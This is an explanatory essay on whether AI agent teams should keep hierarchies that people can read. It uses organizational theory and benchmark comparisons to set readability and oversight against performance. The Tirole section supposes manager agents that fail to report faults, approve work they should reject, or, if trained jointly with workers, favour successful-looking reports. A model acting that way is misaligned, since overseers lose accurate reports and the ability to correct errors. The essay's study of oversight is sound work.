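# Should multi-agent AI systems keep hierarchies that people can read, even when they perform worse?

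## What is a hierarchy of AI agents, and when can a person read it?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search or a file edit, and reads the result before choosing the next. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents work on a shared task and exchange messages or files. Developers build these systems because several agents can search in parallel, specialize in different parts of a job and check one another's work. But a single agent has the full history of its work, while each agent in a team has only its own history and the others' messages, which leave out some of what they know.

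A team also needs a way to decide who does what. In a hierarchy, one agent (the orchestrator) splits up the task, hands the parts to workers and combines what comes back. In a flat team, the agents coordinate as peers, and none of them can order another to redo its work. Many developers prefer the hierarchy partly because they expect people to find it easier to follow. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, which is that central orchestration makes the flow of data explicit and so suits settings where a person steps in. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "hierarchy" means, because the word covers several things, and a system can have some of them without the others.

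### Five arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of 260 configurations, run at Google and MIT. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The paper describes any agent system by four components, S = (A, E, C, Ω). A is the set of agents. E is the environment they act in, such as the web or a code repository. C is the topology, or who can send messages to whom. Ω is the orchestration policy, which determines how the system combines the agents' outputs, whether an orchestrator can override a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when work stops.

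Varying C, Ω and the number of agents gives five arrangements. The last column of the table shows the coordination overhead Kim and colleagues measured, which is the extra work a team does compared with a single agent.

| Arrangement | Who can message whom | How the result comes about | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | nobody | one agent does everything | 0% |
| Independent agents | each agent to a collector | the collector joins the outputs without comparing them | 58% |
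| Orchestrator-worker | orchestrator and each worker | the orchestrator assigns, checks and combines | 285% |
| Flat team | every agent and every other | the agents debate in rounds and reach a consensus | 263% |
| Hybrid team | orchestrator and each worker, plus some workers with each other | the orchestrator decides, after workers have conferred | 515% |

Independent agents are mostly useful as a control. Nobody compares their outputs, so any gain over a single agent comes from parallel work alone. The single agent is on the list because its trace, the record of its messages and actions, is one sequence with one decision-maker. If a single agent does a job as well as any team, there is little reason to argue about which team is easier to read.

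### One report, two teams

In this example, five agents write a market report on a gaming laptop. They are a Researcher, an Analyst, a Writer, a Critic and a Manager. The roles come from an experiment in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026), but the exchanges below are a simplified illustration.

In a strict orchestrator-worker team, every message starts or ends with the Manager. The Manager asks the Researcher for the laptop's specifications and customer reviews. The Researcher returns the specifications but no quotations from customers. The Manager rejects this and says what is missing, and the Researcher sends the quotations. The Manager forwards the material to the Analyst, which returns a list of recurring complaints and their likely causes. The Manager then sends the list to the Writer, which returns a draft, and sends the draft to the Critic,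 which checks its claims against the sources and approves it. The exchange takes ten messages, including two for the revision. Anyone who later wonders why the Researcher did its work twice can find the reason in the Manager's rejection message.

In the flat version, the Researcher sends the same incomplete material to everyone. The Manager, here only a peer, comments that the quotations are missing. The Researcher may or may not go back for them, and the Analyst may have already started. If the Writer needs a quotation, it can ask the Researcher directly. The Critic can object to the draft, but the Writer doesn't have to change it. The report might be just as good, and might be finished sooner. But if it lacks quotations, the trace contains a comment that no agent had a duty to act on, and it is hard to tell which agent was at fault.

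*A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that decentralization alone does not assign responsibility for monitoring dependencies, verifying outcomes or recovering from failures. Under its proposal, each agent that delegates work becomes a local orchestrator and answers for that work, but no agent is in charge of the whole system. Clear responsibility therefore seems to need some authority, though it may not need a hierarchy with one agent at the top.

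### Counting the channels

The case for hierarchy often starts with the number of communication channels. Let n be the number of agents, including the orchestrator. In a star, where every other agent talks only to the orchestrator, there are n − 1 channels. If every agent can talk to every other, there are n(n − 1)/2, because each of the n agents has n − 1 possible partners and multiplying the two counts each pair twice. The five-agent report team has 4 channels in a star and 10 when everyone can talk to everyone. Ten agents have 9 and 45, and a thousand agents have 999 and 499,500.

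These figures count possible channels, but a channel can carry one message or hundreds. In the formal comparison by Kim and colleagues, the number of messages grows as agents times rounds in both the orchestrator-worker and the flat arrangement, because a flat team can debate by having each agent post once per round for all to read. The overheads they measured are also close, with the orchestrator-worker figure slightly higher. A star therefore doesn't guarantee less to read, but it gives a person one place to look, since every exchange has the orchestrator at one end. This also makes the orchestrator a bottleneck, and a person who reads only its messages learns only what it received and passed on.

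### What the word "hierarchy" runs together

The two teams that Agachan and colleagues built were much more alike than the two in the illustration. Roles, worker prompts, tools, models and data were identical. In both teams, the agents worked in the same order and wrote to a shared blackboard, a common record that each agent reads and adds to. In the hierarchical team, the Manager could reject a worker's output and require a revision, at most twice per run. In the flat team, the Manager still passed the work along and could comment, but its instructions stated that it had no authority to reject anything. The researchers took their vocabulary from MOISE+, a language for specifying organizations of software agents, which distinguishes acquaintance, communication and authority links. The two teams had the same communication links and differed in a single authority link, the Manager's power to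 reject work and require revisions.

That design separates authority from communication. The flat Manager routed work without commanding anyone, while the hierarchical Manager commanded workers who could read one another's output without its help. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, also treats control and information flow as separate dimensions, and notes that messages in a system with hierarchical authority can take other routes. One of his examples is an operations center whose field agents report to regional coordinators and also talk among themselves.

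Whether a system has a hierarchy does not determine how much of its work a person can inspect. The blackboard held the work of both the flat and the hierarchical team, so a team without a chain of command can still leave a full log. A system can also have a clear line of delegation but little that an outsider can inspect, and this is common enough that a standard supports it. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another, possibly at a different company, and the receiving agent does not have to expose its plans, tools or prompts. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, note that this appeals to firms that want to keep their implementations private but makes debugging, verification and assigning liability harder. A company can also run an orchestrator behind a product without showing it to users.

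Even a complete record may be unreadable. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a diagnostic tool for systems with a central orchestrator, built because execution logs are often long, unstructured and hard to compare between runs. The five developers consulted for the paper wanted an overview of the outcomes first, then a small set of checkpoints common to all runs (such as "extracted the database schema"), with the raw logs still available underneath. The sample is small, and debugging a system is easier than supervising one live. But these developers had hands-on experience with multi-agent systems, and they did not find the logs readable even when the system had an orchestrator.

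One response is to write the organization down. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that developers specify how agents are connected and what authority each one has, rather than leave this implicit in code, so that an auditor can trace every output to a specific agent and the delegation it acted under. This looks like good practice for a hierarchy, and it seems developers could do the same for a flat team.

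Moore argues that a hierarchy of agents mirrors ordinary management and so gives people a point at which to contribute expertise and intent. This is partly right, because a correction given to an orchestrator can reach all its workers. But a hierarchy doesn't guarantee a chance to step in, since a developer can let it run from start to finish without pausing for anyone. A developer can also require a person's approval before any member of a flat team deletes a file or spends money. Some existing tools that Yan and colleagues survey let developers set breakpoints in an agent's run or reset a message between agents, and breakpoints work whether or not one agent directs the others.

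A claim that a hierarchical system is easier to oversee could rest on any of four properties: who has authority, how messages are routed, what is recorded, or where a person can intervene. We learn little about the other three from an experiment that varies only one.

### Legibility and its price

A system is legible when a person can follow who decided what, on what information, and who was responsible. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more narrowly, for reasoning that is clear and easy to check. Readers have to accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones that look similar, so an easy-to-read summary that hides a mistake is not legible. The paper also separates legibility from explainability, which concerns how a model reached its answer, right or wrong. The two are harder to separate in a team of agents,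 because a supervisor usually wants to know both whether the report is right and which agent introduced the error.

Oversight is a person's ability to see what a system is doing and to correct or stop it in time. Auditability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what happened and which agent caused it. A complete log that nobody reads until a week later provides auditability but no oversight, while an emergency stop provides some oversight even if nobody works out what went wrong.

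The legibility tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to keep a system legible, compared with the best alternative that is less legible. The term comes from work on single models. Kirchner and colleagues trained a language model to write solutions to grade-school math problems that a smaller model could check. The model solved fewer problems than one they trained only for correctness. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracy of the checkable model at 60% and that of the other at 80%.

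Kim and Lee then largely removed the gap in a small experiment of their own. They trained one model only to solve problems and a separate "translator" to turn its solutions into a checkable form. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%. They ran no tests with human readers, and they acknowledge that part of the gap may have come from giving the combined model no room to reason before writing its proof. But the result suggests that the 20-point loss came from one way of getting legibility, and that a different design could lose far fewer points.

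The equivalent for agents would be to let a team organize itself however it works best and have another agent write up what happened. This is harder than the mathematical problem. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, but an account of a team's work could match the team's final report exactly and still attribute a mistake in that report to the wrong agent.

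*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay on the overhead of making AI systems behave as intended, suggests measuring the tax by converting lost performance into the extra computation needed to recover it. If a hierarchical team had to write every report twice and keep the better one to match a flat team, its tax would be 100%. The essay counts development effort and delay separately. The conversion is useful when a hierarchy is a little worse and also uses more tokens, but it assumes that more computation would close the gap, which is false if the hierarchy misses the same insight on every attempt.

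To judge whether a hierarchy is worth keeping, a developer needs to know how much performance, money or time it sacrifices compared with the best alternative for that task (a flat team, a hybrid or a single agent), and how much better a particular person can see, correct or reconstruct the team's work as a result. Benchmark scores are evidence only about what the developer gives up, so the benefit needs separate evidence, preferably from people trying to catch real mistakes.

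*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which one lead agent and 999 helpers, coordinating through a shared database, produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a little over a day. Nobody can follow a thousand agents message by message at that speed, however the agents are organized, so developers have to choose in advance which decisions a person will be able to see.

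## Why do organizations use hierarchies, and does the reasoning carry over to AI agents?

The head of a company with a thousand employees can't follow what each of them does, and most companies that size have layers of managers in between. Economists and organizational theorists have several explanations for this. Some depend on how a task divides into parts, which matters whoever does the work. Others depend on what people want or how they make mistakes, and may not hold for language models.

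Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, use research on human management to design agent teams, but they don't expect every finding to transfer. Agents lack employees' incentives and motivations, since nobody pays or promotes them. A developer can also return an agent to an earlier state, replay its work, or copy it and let the copies try different approaches. Lattimer and colleagues cite research in which agents built on the same or similar models tended to make the same mistakes, and other research in which models tended to agree with what they were told, even when it was wrong. Both tendencies weaken any argument that relies on supervision, because a supervisor is only useful if it can notice that a worker is wrong and say so.

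### Dividing the work into parts

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two imaginary watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of 1,000 parts and often stop to answer the telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds units of ten parts that hold together, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current unit.

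Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus must add 1,000 parts without interruption to finish a watch, and his chance of doing so is 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora needs to add only ten in a row, and his chance is 0.99^10, or about 90%, but he has to succeed 111 times per watch (100 small units, 10 larger ones and the final assembly). On average, Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts for every watch he finishes and Hora about 1,170, so Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated 4,000 because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although nine attempts in ten succeed and use all ten parts.

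Hora's success is a reason to build things from parts that hold together, but he works alone, so it doesn't by itself support a chain of command. Simon used "hierarchy" for any system of parts within parts, even one in which no part is subordinate to another, and kept "formal hierarchy" for bosses and subordinates. He also remarked that even in human organizations, formal hierarchy exists only on paper, where people deal with one another in many ways that the chart leaves out.

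His example of a safe shows why intermediate results help solve problems. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. Someone who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, about 500 attempts are enough, because the searcher can leave that dial alone and move on.

In Herbert Simon's parable, the watchmaker Hora built watches from stable subassemblies, so when a telephone call interrupted him, he lost only the part he was working on. The argument also applies to AI agents, because it concerns the task rather than who does it. For an agent, the equivalent of the telephone call is a mistake that ruins the rest of the attempt. Developers can give a single agent much of Hora's protection more easily by saving its state every few steps and returning to the last good one. But it can be hard to tell which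 saved state was good, because an agent can make a mistake without noticing and carry it into every later state. Long tasks therefore need a way to check progress, such as a software test, a proof checker or a competent reviewer. An orchestrator is one way to provide that check.

Simon also described when a system divides well. In a "nearly decomposable" system, parts affect one another much more strongly within a unit than across units. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room reach about the same temperature in hours, but differences between rooms take days to even out. Let r_ij be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. If we list the cubicles room by room, the large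 values of r_ij sit in square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, and every value outside the blocks is below some small number ε.

Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the whole building.

Near decomposability is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a hierarchy to be legible. If the parts of a job interact only weakly, a supervisor who reads one summary per worker misses little that affects the whole, but otherwise the summaries leave out the interactions that decide the outcome. Agents that write separate software modules with fixed interfaces may come close to Simon's condition, while agents that edit the same function do not. Simon called near decomposability a strong property, although he thought it common in nature and in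 organizations, and a developer can draw the same neat chart for a job that lacks it.

### What gets lost between the layers

Managers in the middle have to pass information along, and some of it gets lost. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson used this to explain why firms do not grow without limit. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his argument at length. Williamson starts from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one case, eighteen people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl became a recognizable cat.

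Williamson defined control, written α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If α is the same at every step and nobody makes up for earlier losses, an organization with n levels, counting the top, carries out a fraction A = α^(n−1) of what the top intended. With four levels and α = 0.9, there are three handovers, so the organization carries out 0.9^3, or about 73%, of what the top intended. If each manager has ten direct subordinates, the top has 1,110 people below it (10 + 100 + 1,000), and the 1,000 at the lowest level do the actual work.

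A manager's span of control is the number of direct subordinates they have, and wider spans mean fewer handovers. The table applies Williamson's formula to an organization with about 1,000 people at the bottom.

| Span of control | Handovers | Intent that reaches the bottom | Managers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 35% | 1,023 |
| 10 | 3 | 73% | 111 |
| 32 | 2 | 81% | 33 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 90% | 1 |

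The last row looks best only because the table holds α at 90%. A manager with a thousand subordinates couldn't read everything they write, so α would fall, whereas it would probably rise for a manager who had only two to supervise closely. If α rose to about 97%, the organization with ten handovers would do as well as the one with three. Adding a layer gives each manager less to read but also adds a handover that can distort the message, so it can either reduce or increase the total loss, as van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn note.

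Information also has to travel upwards, and some is lost on the way. Williamson pointed out that when a firm expands, a busy executive can't take in information from the new parts without giving up some detail about the old ones. The economist Kenneth Boulding thought that the heads of large, authoritarian organizations were especially likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". For oversight, this loss is more worrying than the downward one, because a person who reads a summary of summaries may get a tidy account of work that went quite differently.

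Other economists disputed the model. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that errors add up in proportion to the length of the chain, and that effective monitoring can limit them. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that control loss need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments. Against the first, they argue that monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than its original.

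That seems right for people who repeat a message from memory, but an AI orchestrator can attach the user's original request, word for word, to every task it hands out. The last agent in a chain then reads the same text as the first. Unannounced checks are also easy when the system stores every message. Interpretation is harder to protect, because each orchestrator still decides which part of the request concerns which worker, and each worker leaves things out when it reports back. Williamson's argument therefore applies less strongly to instructions but almost in full to reports, because the person at the top can read no faster than an executive could in 1967.

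A simulation by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn suggests that removing managers doesn't automatically prevent the loss of information. They modeled organizations in which the quality of communication changes over time, and concluded that every organization, hierarchical or not, eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that the person in charge no longer has the information needed to work out what is wrong. That is a strong claim to base on a simulation, and a team of agents that disbands after an hour may never reach that point.

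### Which mistakes a second approval prevents

Hierarchies also combine judgments. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways for a pair of fallible reviewers to select projects. In its hierarchy, a lower bureau forwards the projects it approves to a higher bureau, which must approve them too. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, two firms decide separately, and a project that one firm rejects goes to the other. If each reviewer approves a certain kind of project with probability p, the hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

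Suppose that each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones.

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 30% |
| Both must approve (hierarchy) | 64% | 9% |
| Either can approve (polyarchy) | 96% | 51% |

The hierarchy stops most of the bad projects, but it also rejects more than a third of the good ones. Which rule is better depends on how many projects of each kind there are and what each mistake costs. With 100 good projects that each gain a dollar and 100 bad ones that each lose a dollar, the hierarchy makes $55, a single reviewer $50 and the polyarchy $45. The hierarchy wins because these reviewers approve a bad project more often (30%) than they reject a good one (20%). The two rules disagree only about projects with mixed reviews, which here are 32 good ones and 42 bad ones, so the polyarchy does better if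 missing a good project costs more than about 1.3 times as much as accepting a bad one.

For agents, this suggests requiring a second approval before actions that would be harmful if mistaken and hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending a payment. That is a poor rule for generating ideas, where a bad candidate may waste only a few minutes of computing. If a proof checker will reject every wrong proof anyway, it makes little sense to let a manager throw out approaches that look unpromising.

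Sah and Stiglitz showed that the comparison can change when reviewers choose their own standards. Each firm in the polyarchy knows that other firms have already rejected some of the projects it sees, so it sets a stricter standard. In an example where good and bad projects had equal stakes, the polyarchy then did better when fewer than half of the projects were good, whereas with fixed standards a worse pool of projects had favored the hierarchy. Agents could adjust their standards like this only if they knew that other agents might already have rejected the work.

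They also found that, apart from coordination costs, a polyarchy in which either member can veto a project is equivalent to a hierarchy in which both must approve it. The protection comes from requiring two approvals, a rule that a flat team could adopt without putting anyone in command.

All these figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for two copies of one model. If their verdicts always matched, 30% of the bad projects would still get through despite the second review. If the verdicts have correlation ρ, both reviewers approve with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). At a correlation of 0.5, two reviewers accept 19.5% of bad projects, more than double the 9% in the table. A second reviewer that can see the first one's approval may be even less independent, because models readily agree with what they are told.

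So the argument holds for AI agents only if the developer makes the reviewers differ, for example by using different models or by hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer. Companies get some of this difference without trying, because two managers have usually had different careers.

### Knowledge that stays at the bottom

Hayek made the classic case against central direction in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which was about planning whole economies. He argued that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which vessel is about to sail half-empty, and someone on a factory floor knows which machine is idle. This knowledge can't reach a central planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine the right decision. Hayek concluded that such decisions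 should be left to the "man on the spot".

He didn't think this was enough, however. The man on the spot also has to fit his decisions in with everyone else's, and Hayek thought that prices made this possible. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin economize without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. Agents in a typical flat team have nothing like a price. They coordinate by sending messages, which prices reduce the need for. Hayek's argument therefore supports letting workers settle local matters, but gives much less reason to expect a group of peers to coordinate well. He was also writing about whole economies, so his argument may not carry over to a team of five agents writing one report.

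An agent's knowledge of its part of the job is mostly text, such as the files it has read, its test results and the approaches that failed. Unlike Hayek's shipper, the agent can pass all of this on word for word, in its case to an orchestrator. But an orchestrator that read everything its workers read would lose much of the benefit of having workers. In practice it reads summaries, which can leave out the decisive detail just as Hayek's statistics can. His argument therefore still applies, but the obstacle is the orchestrator's limited capacity to read rather than the difficulty of passing the knowledge on.

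Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who has the information. If an orchestrator approves a worker's plan after reading only the worker's own description of it, the worker has most of the real authority. Likewise, if a person approves whatever the orchestrator recommends, the orchestrator has most of it. In their theory, giving subordinates more real authority encourages initiative but reduces the superior's control. Agents can show initiative without career incentives, so the gain in initiative may be smaller for them, but the loss of control is just as serious.

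The political scientist James C. Scott went further in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), arguing that officials often damage a thing by making it legible. In German scientific forestry, for example, foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were much easier to count, manage and harvest. The first generation of trees grew well. Later ones did badly because the foresters had removed much of the variety that kept the soil and the forest healthy but did not appear in their timber records.

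A developer can make a team of agents legible in two ways. One is to record whatever the agents do, which takes little effort and doesn't change the work. The other is to reorganize the work so that the record is easier to read, with fixed stages and a standard form at every handover. Scott's argument about the German forest applies more to the second. For example, an agent that discovers at the fourth stage that the whole plan rests on a mistake may have no place on the form to report it.

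None of this depends on human psychology, so it carries over to agents. Unlike the foresters, developers can run the same task both ways from the same starting point and measure what the readable version loses. But a short test could miss the damage, just as an inspection of the first generation of trees would have.

### Supervisors who keep quiet and workers who comply

A chain of command also depends on supervisors reporting what they find. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985 working paper, published 1986) examined what happens when members of a hierarchy form coalitions. An owner relies on a supervisor to report on a worker, but the supervisor and worker may both gain by hiding something. If concealing a fault saves the worker $1,000, the worker can offer the supervisor almost that much to stay silent. The owner then has to make honest reporting worth at least $1,000 to the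 supervisor or accept that some reports will be false. Tirole concluded that coalitions can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within the hierarchy.

An ordinary AI agent has no salary to protect and no money to offer, so Tirole's mechanism mostly disappears. A manager agent may still fail to report problems with a worker's output, because it has the same blind spot as the worker, accepts the worker's assurance that all is well, or has instructions that put so much weight on finishing the job that it approves work it should reject. In each case, the person at the top receives an approval that is worth very little, even though the agents made no bargain. Something closer to Tirole's mechanism could return if developers trained a manager and its workers together and rewarded them for reports that look successful.

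A bonus for honest reporting doesn't help a reviewer notice errors it can't see. Developers can give the same work to a fresh reviewer that hasn't seen the worker's explanation, repeat this several times, and compare the verdicts. A company can't reset its managers' memories and ask them again. Tirole's warning that supervision can fail unnoticed also applies to agents, but the causes and remedies differ.

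AI agents also obey for different reasons than employees do. Employees follow instructions partly because they could lose their jobs. In the experiment by Agachan and colleagues, a worker agent faced no penalty for ignoring the Manager, so any compliance came from the way language models respond to authoritative text. Agachan and colleagues compare this with a theory by Kocak, Levinthal and Puranam, in which a leader helps a group reach a clear shared view but may also lead everyone to settle too early on a poor answer. Without a leader, the group tends to drift towards a vague average of its members' views.

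That theory assumes that people who accept a correction actually change their minds. A language model may change only its text to match the Manager's apparent preference. The theory also assumes that the members of a flat group all influence one another at once, but agents usually write in turn and read what came before. So only experiments can show whether a manager agent improves a team's reasoning the way a human leader might.

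### Groups without a formal structure

Freeman (1972) argued in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that any group that meets for long enough develops a structure, and can choose only whether to have a formal one. If so, a group that drops its formal hierarchy because hierarchies distort information and may fail to catch mistakes will still end up with an informal structure. Freeman drew on the women's liberation movement in the United States, where many groups had rejected formal leadership on principle. She wrote that structurelessness "becomes a way of masking power", because influence goes to circles of friends who talk outside meetings and consult one another before decisions. Newcomers don't know whose approval counts, and the group has no way to take away power it never granted.

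Not everyone in the movement accepted this. Black Rose's *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (1974) called Freeman's essay destructive and accused it of distortion. Freeman's essay reports what one activist observed and contains no measurements, so it can't be used to estimate how often informal groups fail. She recommended that groups delegate specific tasks to specific people, keep those people answerable to the group, rotate the jobs and spread information widely, rather than adopt a conventional chain of command.

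Agents don't form friendships, but a flat team of agents could still have hidden leaders. The first agent to post an answer may set the direction for the rest, since models tend to agree with what they read. A more capable or more assertive model might also dominate. The designers wouldn't have chosen this leader, and it wouldn't appear in the system's specification. Freeman's central point therefore seems to apply to agents too. However, her elites could settle matters in private, while agents that communicate only through logged messages leave evidence of who influenced whom. Someone still has to analyze that evidence to find the real structure.

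Freeman also listed four conditions that were almost always present when an unstructured group succeeded. The group had a narrow and specific task, such as producing a newspaper. It was small and its members were alike. They communicated constantly, which she thought limited the group to about five people, or to 10 or 15 if it was made up of overlapping subgroups. More than one person could do each job.

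Several copies of the same model working on one well-defined problem meet these conditions better than most groups of people. So by Freeman's account, a small flat team of agents might do well. The case for formal structure gets stronger as the team grows, the agents become more specialized, or the task becomes less clear.

### A company staffed by agents

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the analogy directly by copying a company's structure. Agents in the roles of chief executive, technology officer and operations officer plan the work and decide how much effort a question deserves. A drafter then writes an answer, a reviewer checks it, and a specialist helps if necessary. Two more agents put the answer into its final form and check the format. In the flat version, all of these agents except the format checker discuss the question as peers.

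Wang and colleagues tested the hierarchy and the flat team with three models on three sets of questions, which gave nine comparisons. The hierarchy scored higher in seven and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens in all nine. The largest gains in score came on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. With GPT-OSS-120B, the hierarchy scored 63 out of 100 on that test and the flat team scored 31.

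These results favor hierarchy, but they don't show which theoretical argument explains them. Some of the savings may come from using fewer agents, since the executives could leave the reviewer and the specialist out of easy questions, while the flat team brought everyone into the discussion. The two versions also differed in how information flowed and who controlled the final answer. Agachan and colleagues, by contrast, changed only the Manager's power to reject work and did not find that it improved the reports.

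Both of the hierarchy's losses came on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning over long stories. The flat team got 69.0% right to the hierarchy's 59.5% with GPT-OSS-120B, and 37.4% to 34.0% with Llama 3.1 8B. The clues in long stories may depend on one another too closely for Simon's kind of division to work.

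## On which tasks does a hierarchy perform worse than a flat team?

OrgAgent's flat team used far more tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than its hierarchy. A fairer test would give both teams the same resources and change only how they coordinate. The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to this and covers a wide range of tasks. They kept prompts and tools the same for all five team arrangements and tried to match the total computation, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

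The orchestrator-worker team had one orchestrator and three workers, with up to five rounds of assigning and checking. The flat team had three agents that worked, read one another's findings and debated for three rounds. Kim and colleagues ran every arrangement with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nearly all of these models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

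### Results on six tasks

The financial questions are ones an entry-level analyst would answer from company filings and news. The web questions require facts from several sites. The office tasks involve things like calendars, email and customer records, and come with 16 tools. In the planning tasks, an agent has to craft an object in the game Minecraft through the right sequence of moves. In the last two benchmarks, agents have to fix real bugs in open-source software (SWE-bench Verified) and carry out jobs on a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench).

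The table gives average success rates across models, with the change relative to a single agent in parentheses. The last column shows the orchestrator-worker team's lead over the flat team in percentage points.

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator-worker | Flat team | Hierarchy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% (+57%) | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) | +2 |
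| Web browsing | 31.8% | 21% (−35%) | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) | −3 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 56% (−11%) | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) | −4 |
| Planning | 56.8% | 17.0% (−70.0%) | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) | −5 |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 44.4% (−14.9%) | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) | +1 |
| Command line | 34.4% | 35.0% (+1.7%) | 27.8% (−19.2%) | 32.2% (−6.5%) | −4 |

The hierarchy scored lower than the flat team on four tasks and higher on two, and the widest gap was five points. A simple average over the six tasks gives the hierarchy 44.0%, the flat team 46.1% and the single agent 45.5%. The largest differences are between teams and single agents. On planning, the hybrid team was the best of the teams but still did 39% worse than a single agent, and it did not come first on any task.

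Some of the gaps between the hierarchy and the flat team could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues used 50 to 100 problems per model on the first four tasks but only 20 on the last two. If every attempt counts as an independent trial, the standard error of a gap is about two points on web browsing, office tasks and planning, three on financial analysis and five on the last two. Judged roughly this way, only the gaps on planning and office tasks are large relative to their standard errors. On software repair, the hierarchy had the higher average, but the flat team did better with three of the models, worse with two and equally well with four.

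The single agent, whose trace is the easiest to follow, beat every kind of team on planning and software repair and scored within a point of the best on the command line. On these tasks, a developer can therefore get the most readable record with little or no loss in performance. The flat team beat everything else only on web browsing and office tasks. Choosing a legible arrangement instead would lower the score by about three points on web browsing and three and a half on office tasks, where the single agent scored slightly higher than the hierarchy.

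### Why a team can do worse than one agent

Kim and colleagues read the traces to find out why performance on planning fell so much. To craft a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed the diorite on the crafting grid. A hierarchical team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third worker was needed, because the recipe took one step to find and every agent could already see the inventory.

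Dividing work this way hurts a team in two ways. Agents lose some context when they compress it into messages, and the team has to spread a fixed token budget over more turns, where a turn is one step of reasoning and response. The single agent took 7.2 turns on average, independent agents 11.4, the flat team 26.1, the orchestrator-worker team 27.7 and the hybrid team 44.3. A team's overhead is the percentage by which its turns exceed the single agent's. With a budget of 4,800 tokens, a single agent has about 670 per turn, the flat team 184 and the orchestrator-worker team 173.

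Larger teams spread the budget more thinly still. For n agents, Kim and colleagues fitted the curve

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. They concluded that each agent's reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. Their own tests with larger teams were less clear-cut, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

The single agent, the hierarchy and the flat team may also not have used the same amount of computation. Their success rates were similar, but the single agent got about three times as many successes per token as either of the others, so it must have used fewer tokens. Perhaps the fixed budget covered reasoning but not messages. The comparison between the hierarchy and the flat team is safer, because they took almost the same number of turns.

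For the same reason, the split budget can't explain why those two scored differently. How information travels may explain more. In the flat team, an agent that finds a useful web page can tell the others directly. In the hierarchy, the other agents learn of it only if the worker reports it and the orchestrator includes it in its next instruction. The flat team's agents also overlapped more in their work, and Kim and colleagues suggest that this repetition caught mistakes on the office tasks. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

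### The 45% threshold

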